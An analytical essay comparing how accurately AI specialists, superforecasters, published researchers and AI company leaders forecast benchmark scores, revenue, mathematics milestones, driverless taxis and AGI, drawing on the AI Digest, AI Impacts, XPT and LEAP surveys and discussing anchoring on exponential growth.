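Some surveys collected forecasts from AI specialists but not from superforecasters. Researchers can measure the specialists' accuracy and compare it with that of a simple rule, such as predicting no change. They can't tell whether generalists would have done better, because that requires a second group answering the same questions at the same time. The main advantage of these surveys is that they have hundreds or thousands of respondents, while some of the XPT's AI questions had only five specialists.

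Two surveys from around December 2024 suggest very different things about how well specialists forecast. In one, respondents, most of whom had some experience in AI, made nearly correct predictions of several benchmark scores a year ahead. In the other, published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem. AI solved it in 2026, but their median forecast was about 2054.

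### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public, recruited forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 421 people took part. Of these, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years of it. A few were also accomplished forecasters, so the sample was not purely one of specialists.

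Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

Respondents predicted what the best score on each of five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so the starting scores in the table are from after that announcement.

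| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

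On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code a model starts with, and a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. All five median forecasts were closer to the actual results than a forecast of no change would have been, though only slightly on SWE-bench Verified. Only two of the five predicted gains over the starting scores were close to the actual gains. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points on Cybench, where the actual gain was 47, and 16 points on SWE-bench Verified, where it was 9.

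Some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because a model that does well on cybersecurity tasks might attract scrutiny. Others thought the benchmark was hard and didn't extrapolate the trend in its scores. Specialists expected too much on some questions, including SWE-bench Verified. Their median forecast of 88% was slightly higher than the 87% of problems solved by at least one of the many models Epoch AI had tested.

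The FrontierMath forecast was very close to the actual result because several errors cancelled out. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The starting score of 24% also came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI measured the final score. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was about 18.7%, so the gain during 2025 was 22 points, rather than 17, if Epoch AI's results are used for both scores.

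That also complicates a comparison with LEAP. About half a year after the AI Digest survey, LEAP's experts saw a starting score of 19% and predicted 31% for the same date. The AI Digest respondents were closer to the result, but their higher starting score could account for about half of the 9-point difference between the medians.

The other results have problems too. The RE-Bench score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other leading models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents were partly forecasting scores on a version of the test that didn't exist yet.

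Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result. That is fairly good calibration, though only about a third of the people who answered each question gave a valid range.

### Benchmark accuracy and beliefs about HLMI

The benchmark results give no reason to trust earlier HLMI dates over later ones, or the reverse. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that, taken naively, the accurate benchmark forecasts suggest HLMI is on track for 2030, the respondents' median date. (The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress.) But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, by a margin that chance could easily explain.

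Epoch AI suggests this is because people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores mean. Someone who thinks benchmarks leave out most of what makes real work difficult can predict rapid gains on them and still expect HLMI to take decades.

Members of the AI Futures Project did well. Of the three it names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 ranked forecasters, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They gained most on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern about technology, where the change was smaller than the median forecast. Each did worst on a benchmark where he had overestimated progress, which was SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for Larsen and Kokotajlo.

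### The revenue forecast

The survey's largest error on an economic question was about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Respondents may have started from the wrong figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the latest total, but OpenAI's part of that dated from August 2024. By the end of the year, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. Many of the respondents who explained their forecasts expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the corrected figure gives only

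3 × $6.4 billion = $19.2 billion

which is still $11 billion too low. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

The old figure may have misled only people who mistook it for a December one. Going from $4.7 billion in August 2024 to $16 billion at the end of 2025 requires revenue to grow about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached $6.4 billion by December 2024, as it actually did. For people who noticed the date, the whole error would then have been in the growth rate for 2025.

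Another possible explanation is that respondents forecast the year's total revenue, which is lower than the annualised figure when revenue is growing. This probably wasn't common, since nine of the 33 written explanations clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year. Anyone who multiplied the survey's figure by a growth rate would also have got an annualised forecast, even if they meant to forecast the full year.

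Ajeya Cotra, who came third overall, later described her own forecasts as somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the revenue result, the lowest share for any question. LEAP's superforecasters later underestimated revenue too, so generalists may not have predicted the growth either.

### OpenAI's risk levels and public concern

In 2023 OpenAI published a framework that rated the risk from its models in several areas as low, medium, high or critical. Respondents estimated the chance that the company would raise each rating during 2025.

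| Area | Change | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The Brier score of the three medians with a result is

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

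which is about the same as answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much, especially when one company decides all the answers.

The 30% forecast accounted for most of the error. Many respondents argued that a model was unlikely to help experts develop a truly new kind of threat. But a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of "high" by giving people with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a known kind of threat. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that condition. It is less clear whether such help works in practice, since the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no clear rise in the share of beginners who finished the core tasks.

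The survey also asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The figure had been about 0.4% in late 2024. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was 0.625%. A no-change forecast would have missed by about 0.2 points, compared with 1.4 for the median. Some respondents who gave forecasts above 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to sharply raise concern. But Epoch AI suspects that most people simply picked a small round number such as 2%, which is a large error when the true figure is below 1%.

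### Published researchers' dates for milestones

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading AI journals. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Almost all the questions stayed the same across the first three rounds, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

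For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six venues in the previous year. They offered $50 for taking part, and 15% responded. The survey covered 39 tasks, but each person predicted dates for only four. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

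That definition makes the forecasts hard to score, because nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done if it had tried. The survey also has no official procedure for deciding when AI has reached a milestone. The last column of this table is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

| Round | Milestone | Date given a 50% chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Translating languages | 2024 | Arguably met by 2023 |
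| 2016 | Writing a high-school essay | 2026 | Arguably met by 2023 |
| 2016 | Driving a truck | 2027 | Still open |
| 2023 | Fine-tuning a language model without help | 2028 or earlier | Probably met by the end of 2025 |
| 2023 | Proving publishable mathematical theorems | More than ten years away | Met by October 2026 |
| 2024 | Solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 | Met in September 2026 |

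The researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted progress in language fairly well. If GPT-4 was good enough at translation and school essays when it came out in 2023, seven years after the survey, their predicted dates were too late by only one year for translation and three years for essays. The evidence on fine-tuning is indirect. One of RE-Bench's problems is to fine-tune the language model GPT-2, and by the end of 2025 the best AI score on the benchmark was above the human baseline.

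The specialists' forecast dates for mathematics were much too late. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems besides Navier–Stokes. The 2023 survey gave only six of its 39 tasks less than a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, and AI was solving mathematical problems of this kind within three.

The 2022 round closed a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and researchers seem to have soon found its forecasts too cautious. In the next round, the dates for 21 of 32 repeated tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later. Dates moved one year earlier on average while about 15 months passed, so the average expected wait shrank by more than two years. The median date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047.

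Some forecasts moved later, however. Researchers in the newer surveys gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that the surveys shared, and also for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons. Some of this is unavoidable, because if the expected year passes and AI still can't do the task, the next forecast has to be later. But it also means that researchers came to think the 2016 forecasts were too optimistic in some areas.

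### How far out the 2054 forecast was

A median date of 2054 doesn't mean researchers were sure that nothing would happen before then. Suppose they thought a solution equally likely in every year. A 50% chance over the 30 years from the end of 2024 then implies a chance of

1 − 0.5^(1.75/30) ≈ 4%

by September 2026, and about 7% by the end of 2027. If they expected AI to speed up later on, they gave the early years even less.

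LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, though LEAP also counted solutions to which AI had only contributed substantially. The two groups hardly differed over such a short period and disagreed mostly about later years. The same calculation gives the published researchers about 31% by 2040, roughly half the LEAP median. The published researchers were 28 years off, but that figure makes them look much worse than other specialists whose forecasts for 2026 were nearly as low.

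AI Impacts' question wording could also have moved the median date for the mathematics milestone. In 2023 it asked half of the respondents for the probability of a milestone within a given number of years, and the other half for the number of years until a given probability. For HLMI, the first version gave a 50% chance after 34 years and the second after 17. Sarma and colleagues list such wording effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Even if a different wording had halved the wait for the mathematics milestone, the median date would have been 2039.

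Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the published dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. In 2023 AI Impacts averaged the probabilities and treated "never" as 100 million years. If a fifth of respondents say "never", the others must average 62.5% for the group to average 50%, which can add years to the date. This affects distant dates far more than the low probabilities for 2026.

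### Horizon, self-selection and effort

The AI Digest forecasts look so much better partly because they covered only a year. Respondents knew roughly where each score stood, and four of the five benchmarks had a maximum score of 100%. LEAP's experts also did much better on FrontierMath for the end of 2025 than for 2027 or 2030, which suggests that forecast length matters even when the people and the benchmark stay the same. But the short time frame can't be the whole explanation, since the AI Digest group's revenue forecast also covered a year and was too low by almost half.

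The kind of question also affects accuracy. Benchmark scores usually rise in several steps that forecasters can extrapolate from, but a famous problem is either unsolved or solved, so forecasters have no intermediate scores to use.

The two surveys also had very different respondents. AI Digest's mostly came from the audience of a publication about AI progress, so they had probably already seen many of these benchmark results. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, while 38% of respondents in AI Impacts' 2023 round gave at least a 10% chance. The two surveys defined HLMI in nearly the same way, but the median date for its arrival was 2030 in AI Digest's survey and 2047 in AI Impacts'.

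In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled several groups about when AI would be able to do most human jobs (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 65% replied, and their median date was 2040. Among the 100 most cited AI authors, 29% replied, and their median date was 2050.

AI Impacts tried to limit self-selection by keeping its invitations vague and writing to each author individually. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field, but the main bias AI Impacts could measure probably made the dates slightly later than a more representative sample would have given. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner.

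However, the AI Digest respondents who gave the earliest dates for HLMI did not predict benchmark results more accurately than the others. This weakens the self-selection explanation, since they should have done better if expecting fast progress made people accurate. Familiarity with the benchmarks may have helped more than enthusiasm.

Published researchers also had little reason to think hard about their answers. The survey took about 15 minutes and covered many subjects besides milestones, and the $50 payment didn't depend on accuracy. In 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 people who rated an event as less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. They describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and AI Impacts recommends treating the dates as rough estimates.

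AI Digest gave its forecasters starting scores and ranked them on a public leaderboard, which probably encouraged more care. Some people still predicted RE-Bench scores above the estimated theoretical maximum of 1.82, but a few such answers hardly affect the median of hundreds.

More effort and more interest in AI might not have made the mathematics forecast more accurate. Todd follows AI closely but gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. The published researchers' forecast of 2054 implies the same chance by that date if the chance is equal every year.

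## AI questions on which specialists expected too much

On most AI questions with known answers, specialists underestimated progress and superforecasters underestimated it more. That could mean the specialists understood AI better, or only that they were more enthusiastic about it. If they were only more enthusiastic, there should also be questions on which they expected too much and generalists came closer. A clear case needs a known answer, a specialist median that was too optimistic, and a generalist forecast on the same question that was closer to the result.

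No XPT or LEAP question about AI with a published result clearly meets all three conditions. Two XPT questions about climate technology do, and a LEAP question about driverless taxis may once the 2027 figures are in. Some famous specialists have made public predictions that failed, but no panel of generalists made matching forecasts.

### The XPT and LEAP questions

In the XPT, AI specialists underestimated all three benchmark scores and the Olympiad result, and experts of all kinds underestimated spending on training. The experts were probably closer than the superforecasters on chip prices too. The experts' forecasts of training efficiency on ImageNet would count as too high only if the organisers scored them against an outdated list.

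LEAP had at least three questions about the end of 2025. The results for FrontierMath and AI-assisted work were above the experts' medians. A third question was about the average score on four benchmarks: the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, its hardest tier, SWE-bench Verified, and ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, to average 35%.

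Epoch AI gives final scores for 2025 of 40.7% on the easier FrontierMath tiers and 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Even with zeros on the other two benchmarks, the average would be

(40.7 + 80.9) / 4 = 30.4%

if the best score on each benchmark may come from a different model. The experts' forecast was therefore too high only if the other two scores averaged less than about 9%. The superforecasters' forecasts were similar, so a miss would have revealed little about which group was better.

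The laboratory trial of 2025 is the closest to an example of AI specialists overestimating by more than superforecasters. Both groups in the trial overestimated the beginners' success with AI, the virologists by more, but the virologists were specialists in biology rather than AI. In the AI Digest survey, respondents expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and too much public concern about technology, but the survey had no separate panel of generalists to compare them with.

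### Green hydrogen and carbon capture

Participants in the XPT predicted what hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost in 2024 and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air that year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups were too optimistic on both questions, and that the superforecasters were closer on each.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Midpoint | Result |
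|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green hydrogen, price per kilogram in 2024 | $3.50 | $4.50 | $4.00 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024, megatonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters were closer than the experts, but still far off. Their hydrogen forecast missed by $3.00 and the experts' by $4.00. On air capture, they expected 32 times the actual amount, while the experts expected 60 times. A forecast of zero capture would have been off by 0.01 megatonnes, compared with 0.31 for the superforecasters.

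The XPT recruited only nine climate specialists, so one or two people could have moved their median a long way. They specialized in the risks of climate change and didn't necessarily know much about the cost of building a hydrogen plant.

Even so, it matters that specialists tend to expect more. When two groups give different medians, the closer one is whichever lies on the same side of their midpoint as the result. The experts would have been closer on hydrogen if the price had fallen below $4.00. Similarly, a group that always expects fast progress will be closer on every question where progress is fast, whether or not its members know anything useful.

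If one group predicts 60 for every question and another predicts 40, and half the results are 90 and half are 10, each group will be closer on half the questions. Neither will have shown any insight. A group with insight would give high forecasts when the result is going to be 90 and low forecasts when it is going to be 10.

The XPT can't show whether AI specialists have that kind of insight, because the people who were too optimistic about hydrogen were not the people who did better on AI. Testing for it would require AI questions on which progress was slow, and the XPT had hardly any.

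LEAP gives a little evidence that its experts aren't uniformly optimistic, since they expected much less from AI-discovered drugs by 2040 than superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the eighth survey, the experts also gave a slightly later date for AGI than superforecasters did.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the best candidate for a question about AI itself on which specialists expected too much. Specialists and companies have been predicting them for more than a decade, and between about 2017 and 2022 many in the industry talked as if the problem were nearly solved. Since then some companies have given up, including Cruise, one of the best known. In late 2024 driverless cars provided only about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips, by LEAP's estimate.

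For 2027, Murphy and colleagues report medians of 7% among experts, 2% among superforecasters and 5% among the public. The superforecasters' median will be closer than the experts' if the true share is below 4.5%, and the experts won't have expected too much if it is above 7%.

The forecasts imply very different growth rates. The 0.27% estimate is for the last quarter of 2024, about 2.6 years before the middle of 2027. The share would have to slightly more than double every year to reach 2% by then, and grow about 3.5-fold every year to reach 7%.

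One LEAP panellist did a similar calculation from the size of the fleet. Waymo, the largest US operator, had about 1,500 cars and planned to have 3,500 by 2026, roughly 2.3 times as many. The panellist estimated that if the fleet kept growing at that rate each year, Waymo would provide 1.4% of all rides in January 2028 and 18% in January 2031. The first estimate is close to the superforecasters' 2% for 2027, but the second is close to the experts' 20% for 2030 and more than twice the superforecasters' 8%.

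The same steady growth could make the superforecasters' forecasts look more accurate in 2027 and the experts' look more accurate in 2030. The panellist's forecast was higher than this trend because Tesla already has factories and might deploy far more cars than Waymo.

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who works on LEAP, forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. In an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, Mayland compared the technology to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies would have to raise money and build the cars before they could expand. Mayland also considered what would be likely to make the forecast wrong. It could be too high if an accident led regulators to stop the expansion for a year, which matters a great deal for something that doubles annually. It could be too low because Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, might manage to turn cars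 already on the road into driverless taxis almost overnight.

None of this required much knowledge of machine learning. The disagreement was mostly about manufacturing and regulation, where AI specialists have no obvious advantage.

### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The website AI Forecast Ledger, which scores well-known predictions about AI, counts this as a miss in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The number of US radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. Researchers project that the supply will grow by another 25.7% between 2023 and 2055 without ending the shortage.

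These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, because the shortage would have been worse if medical schools had followed it. But he predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists, which employment figures don't measure. The website counted the prediction as correct only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, which is a different and stricter claim. A program could read many kinds of scan better than radiologists and still leave them with plenty to do, or hospitals might not adopt it.

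This distinction affects many supposed overestimates. A forecaster can predict a system's abilities fairly accurately but badly misjudge their effects.

Hinton's confidence was also unusual among specialists. AI Impacts surveyed 352 AI researchers in the same year, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared their answers with events. The researchers' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, so they did not generally expect too much. Only one result was outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten people at the video game *Angry Birds* by then, and it hadn't.

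### What company leaders predicted for 2025

The heads of AI companies have made some of the boldest predictions with specific dates. In May 2024 Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, was asked how long it would be until AGI. He answered "Next year", according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), a sceptical article on company leaders' forecasts. In December 2024 he wrote that it was increasingly likely that AI would "superset the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025".

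Intelligibberish also reports that in March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council on Foreign Relations he expected AI to write 90% of code in three to six months. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

AI Forecast Ledger counts Musk's December prediction and those of Amodei and Altman as missed. Musk's is hard to score exactly because there is no single scale for intelligence. But when LEAP surveyed its panel in April 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time took an expert an hour and a half. A system that often fails at longer tasks experts can do is not smarter than every individual person. Whether Altman's prediction missed depends on what counts as joining the workforce, because many people were already using agents for some of their work in 2025.

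How accurate Amodei's prediction was depends on which code it covered. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), it later became a claim about code written at Anthropic. That claim is much easier to satisfy, since few companies can have adopted Anthropic's models as quickly as Anthropic itself.

One of the five settled predictions on the website came true, but this is weak evidence about specialists in general because the website collects the loudest predictions, which are likely to be more extreme than the typical specialist's. The successful prediction was the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Six more predictions are still open, and the website lists three of them as on track.

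Company leaders also have reasons to sound optimistic. Intelligibberish calls their predictions marketing, because they attract investment and carry no penalty when they fail. That may be too cynical, but a remark in an interview differs from a forecast by someone who will lose a prize for being wrong.

Most specialists did not share these views. One LEAP panellist called the 90% prediction "a fantastic dud", and another remarked that self-driving cars had always fallen short of Musk's promises. In the XPT, the median AI specialist gave only a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, so both would have thought AGI unlikely to arrive in 2025.

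The superforecasters were only slightly closer on that point. If both groups had given those probabilities to AGI by the end of 2025, the specialists' Brier score would have been 0.0081 and the superforecasters' 0.0001, a difference of 0.008. That assumption overstates their probabilities for 2025, because the question allowed five more years. The specialists' lead on the Olympiad question was about 0.12, or 15 times that difference.

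LEAP asked what share of its panellists would call AI progress "rapid" at the end of 2030. This question came closer to the leaders' claims, because "rapid" meant that AI matched or surpassed the best people in most fields. Superforecasters' answers averaged 14%, compared with 23% for experts and 26% for the public. If progress falls short of that description, superforecasters could again be the most accurate group and the public the least accurate.

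Other remarks by company leaders are too vague to score, such as Altman's statement that there will be ten-person companies worth a billion dollars "pretty soon". According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP asked a similar but more precise question about when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. The median forecasts were 2032 for experts, 2033 for superforecasters and 2031 for the public.

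### Whether the leaders were only late

Benjamin Todd, the LEAP panellist who compared many recent forecasts with events, thinks the leaders of AI companies, including Amodei, were right about what would happen and only slightly too optimistic about when. He suggests that a reader who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

We can test this by multiplying the wait in each prediction by three, the top of Todd's range. Todd gave the rule for company leaders' predictions about six months ahead, so applying it to a prediction like Hinton's is a stretch, but the result is still informative.

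| Prediction | Made in | Original deadline | Deadline with three times the wait | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: deep learning does better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021 | 2031 | The number of radiologists has grown |
| Musk: AGI "next year" | May 2024 | End of 2025 | Early 2029 | Missed the original deadline |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one person | December 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | Missed the original deadline |
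| Hassabis: AI solves a Millennium problem | January 2025 | July 2026 | July 2029 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | September 2026 | Missed the original deadline, and the claim narrowed to Anthropic |

The mathematics prediction supports Todd best. Demis Hassabis was about two months early, although the solution came from another company. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also predicted the recent progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy", but Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who got it right.

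Amodei's prediction is the only missed one in the table whose extended deadline has passed. Under Todd's rule, it counts as on time only if AI was writing 90% of all code by September 2026. Showing that would require a measurement of the whole industry, not just Anthropic. If AI had reached 90% at Anthropic but not elsewhere, the prediction would have been wrong about how fast other companies change, which is a different mistake from being a few months early.

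Musk's predictions haven't yet failed by this standard, but the standard is very loose. By March 2026 he was predicting AGI by the end of that year. Someone who always predicts "next year" can always claim to be merely late, so the reply is meaningful only if its supporters say in advance how long a delay would count as failure.

Several of the leaders' larger predictions are still unresolved. In January 2025 Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", and Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Hassabis said in August 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Todd wrote in October 2026 that there had been no large effect on employment yet, but the period Amodei gave runs until 2030.

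The strongest evidence for Todd's view comes from people who don't run AI companies. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* has proved about 70% to 90% right on speed. Something it placed a year ahead would therefore have taken

12 / 0.9 ≈ 13 months to 12 / 0.7 ≈ 17 months

which is well within Todd's range. On revenue the scenario was too cautious. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

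So the reply works quite well for predictions about what AI systems can do and what their makers earn. It doesn't work for Hinton's prediction about radiologists as most people understood it, because the number of radiologists went up rather than falling a few months late.

### What the overestimates have in common

Most of the overestimates were about what people and institutions would do with a technology. A developer can run a model on a benchmark without anyone's permission, but these outcomes depended on someone building a hydrogen plant, a city allowing driverless taxis on its streets, or beginners in the laboratory trial doing the work by hand.

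A LEAP panellist gave a general reason to expect this. When some parts of an economy become much faster, the slow parts matter more. If world shipping increased enormously, for example, a blockage in the Suez Canal would cost far more than it does now. The panellist thought there might be thousands of such bottlenecks, most of which nobody would notice until AI had sped up everything around them.

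But some forecasts about deployment have been too low. Specialists greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue and the cost of training runs, and slightly underestimated the share of work hours in which people use AI. All three depended on customers, investors or builders as well as on capable models.

One explanation is that people could start using chatbots on computers they already owned, and many didn't have to choose a new product. As one LEAP panellist put it, "you don't 'go to AI', your software already has AI". Forecasts may be too high mainly where progress has to wait for a regulator, a hospital or a new factory, rather than for every technology used outside the laboratory.

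Two of the misses, on SWE-bench Verified and *Angry Birds*, don't fit this explanation, because both run entirely on a computer. The miss on SWE-bench Verified was small, and perhaps no leading laboratory tried very hard to win at *Angry Birds*. But such excuses are easy to find afterwards, and the whole pattern rests on a few cases.

Like the climate specialists, the XPT's superforecasters were far too optimistic about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. But they were less optimistic than the specialists, which made them more accurate than the climate specialists on carbon capture and less accurate than the AI specialists on benchmarks.

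LEAP's questions for 2027 could test the explanation that regulation and manufacturing slow things down. If it is right, the superforecasters should be closer than the experts on driverless taxis. The superforecasters also gave the lower forecast for AI's share of US electricity use, predicting a rise from an estimated 1% in 2024 to 3%, while the experts predicted 4%. That question is a harder test because AI companies have plenty of money to spend on data centres but still need permits and power lines.

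## Do generalists anchor on the status quo?

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress on most of the questions that now have answers. One explanation is that they learned to forecast politics and economics, where things usually stay much as they are, and kept expecting little change when forecasting a technology that grows exponentially. Forecasters did often expect growth to slow when it didn't. But AI specialists made the same mistake, and in LEAP they made it to almost the same degree.

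### The argument

In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Important AI quantities grow exponentially.
2. Generalists start from a quantity's present value, or from how fast it has changed over the long run, and don't adjust far enough.
3. This habit, rather than missing information, made their forecasts too low.
4. Specialists are less prone to it.

Anchoring is a reason to trust specialists more than generalists only if all four conditions are true. A forecaster who thinks the largest training run costs $10 million when it costs $50 million will forecast too low even if they judge the growth rate perfectly. And if specialists anchor just as much as generalists, anchoring can't explain why the specialists' forecasts were more accurate.

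A participant in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT suspected that seeing the current score had led less knowledgeable forecasters to predict too low. One XPT team quoted by Hadshar wrote that its lower spending forecasts, including its median, "anchor on present project costs with a modest multiplier". Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress more than anyone else did, and he blames a habit similar to anchoring for his own low forecasts.

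Others have defended the low forecasts. Some XPT teams argued that very fast growth seldom lasts. A commenter on Hadshar's personal post thought the spending forecasts were low but not ridiculous for 2022. Josh Rosenberg of FRI showed that one critic had made these forecasts look lower than they were.

### How exponential growth leads to low forecasts

Suppose a quantity is 1, then 2, then 4 in three successive years. The table shows what three simple rules predict next.

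| Years ahead | No change | Straight line | Continued doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 32 |

After one year, the straight line is only 25% below continued doubling, but after three years it is less than a third as high. A forecaster who extrapolates in a straight line can therefore look quite accurate on questions about next year and very inaccurate on questions about 2030.

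Different mistakes can produce the same forecast. Suppose a quantity has been doubling every year, now stands at 4, and is forecast three years ahead. One person may forecast 10 by extending a straight line from the last year's increase. Another may understand doubling but expect growth to slow to 60%, 30% and then 20% a year, which also gives about 10. A third may expect doubling to continue but believe the present value is 1.25, which also reaches 10 after three doublings. Strictly speaking, only someone who forecasts a value near 4 out of habit is anchoring on the status quo.

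### Why early benchmark gains look small

A benchmark score can't keep doubling because it can't exceed 100%. Scores often follow something like an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. The simplest S-curve uses the odds of a correct answer,

s / (1 − s)

where s is the score. A score of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one right answer for every four wrong ones. On this curve, the odds grow by the same factor every year. If a model starts at 2% and the odds quadruple each year, the scores are:

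| Year | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | |
| 1 | 7.5% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 17 |
| 3 | 57% | 32 |
| 4 | 84% | 27 |
| 5 | 95% | 11 |

Someone who saw the first year's gain of 5.5 points and extended it in a straight line would predict about 30% for year 5.

Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. This is roughly right in terms of odds, which slightly more than double in both cases. At high probabilities, the odds can more than double without the probability doubling. A rise from 80% to 90% multiplies the odds by 2.25, exactly as much as a rise from 10% to 20%.

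On MATH, the best score went from about 7% in January 2021 to 94.8% at the end of 2024, so the odds of a correct answer roughly quadrupled each year on average. But they rose almost 14-fold in the first year and a half, nearly all of it on the day Google released Minerva's result, and then little more than doubled in the following year.

An S-curve isn't a reliable forecasting rule either. The best score on FrontierMath rose from about 1% to 19% in the ten months before April 2025. An S-curve that continued this growth in the odds would have given about 76% for the end of 2025, while a straight line would have given 34%, much closer to the actual score of 40.7%. For September 2026, the S-curve's 98% was closer than the straight line's 50% to the actual score of 94%.

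The S-curve forecast is also very sensitive to small differences in the first score. A starting score of 2% instead of 1% would have lowered the forecast for the end of 2025 from 76% to 64%. A forecaster in the summer of 2025 could have understood exponential growth and still chosen the straight line.

### Which AI quantities grow exponentially

Several important quantities in AI are growing exponentially. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 2.6-fold a year, and the combined revenue of three leading AI companies grew almost fivefold in 2025.

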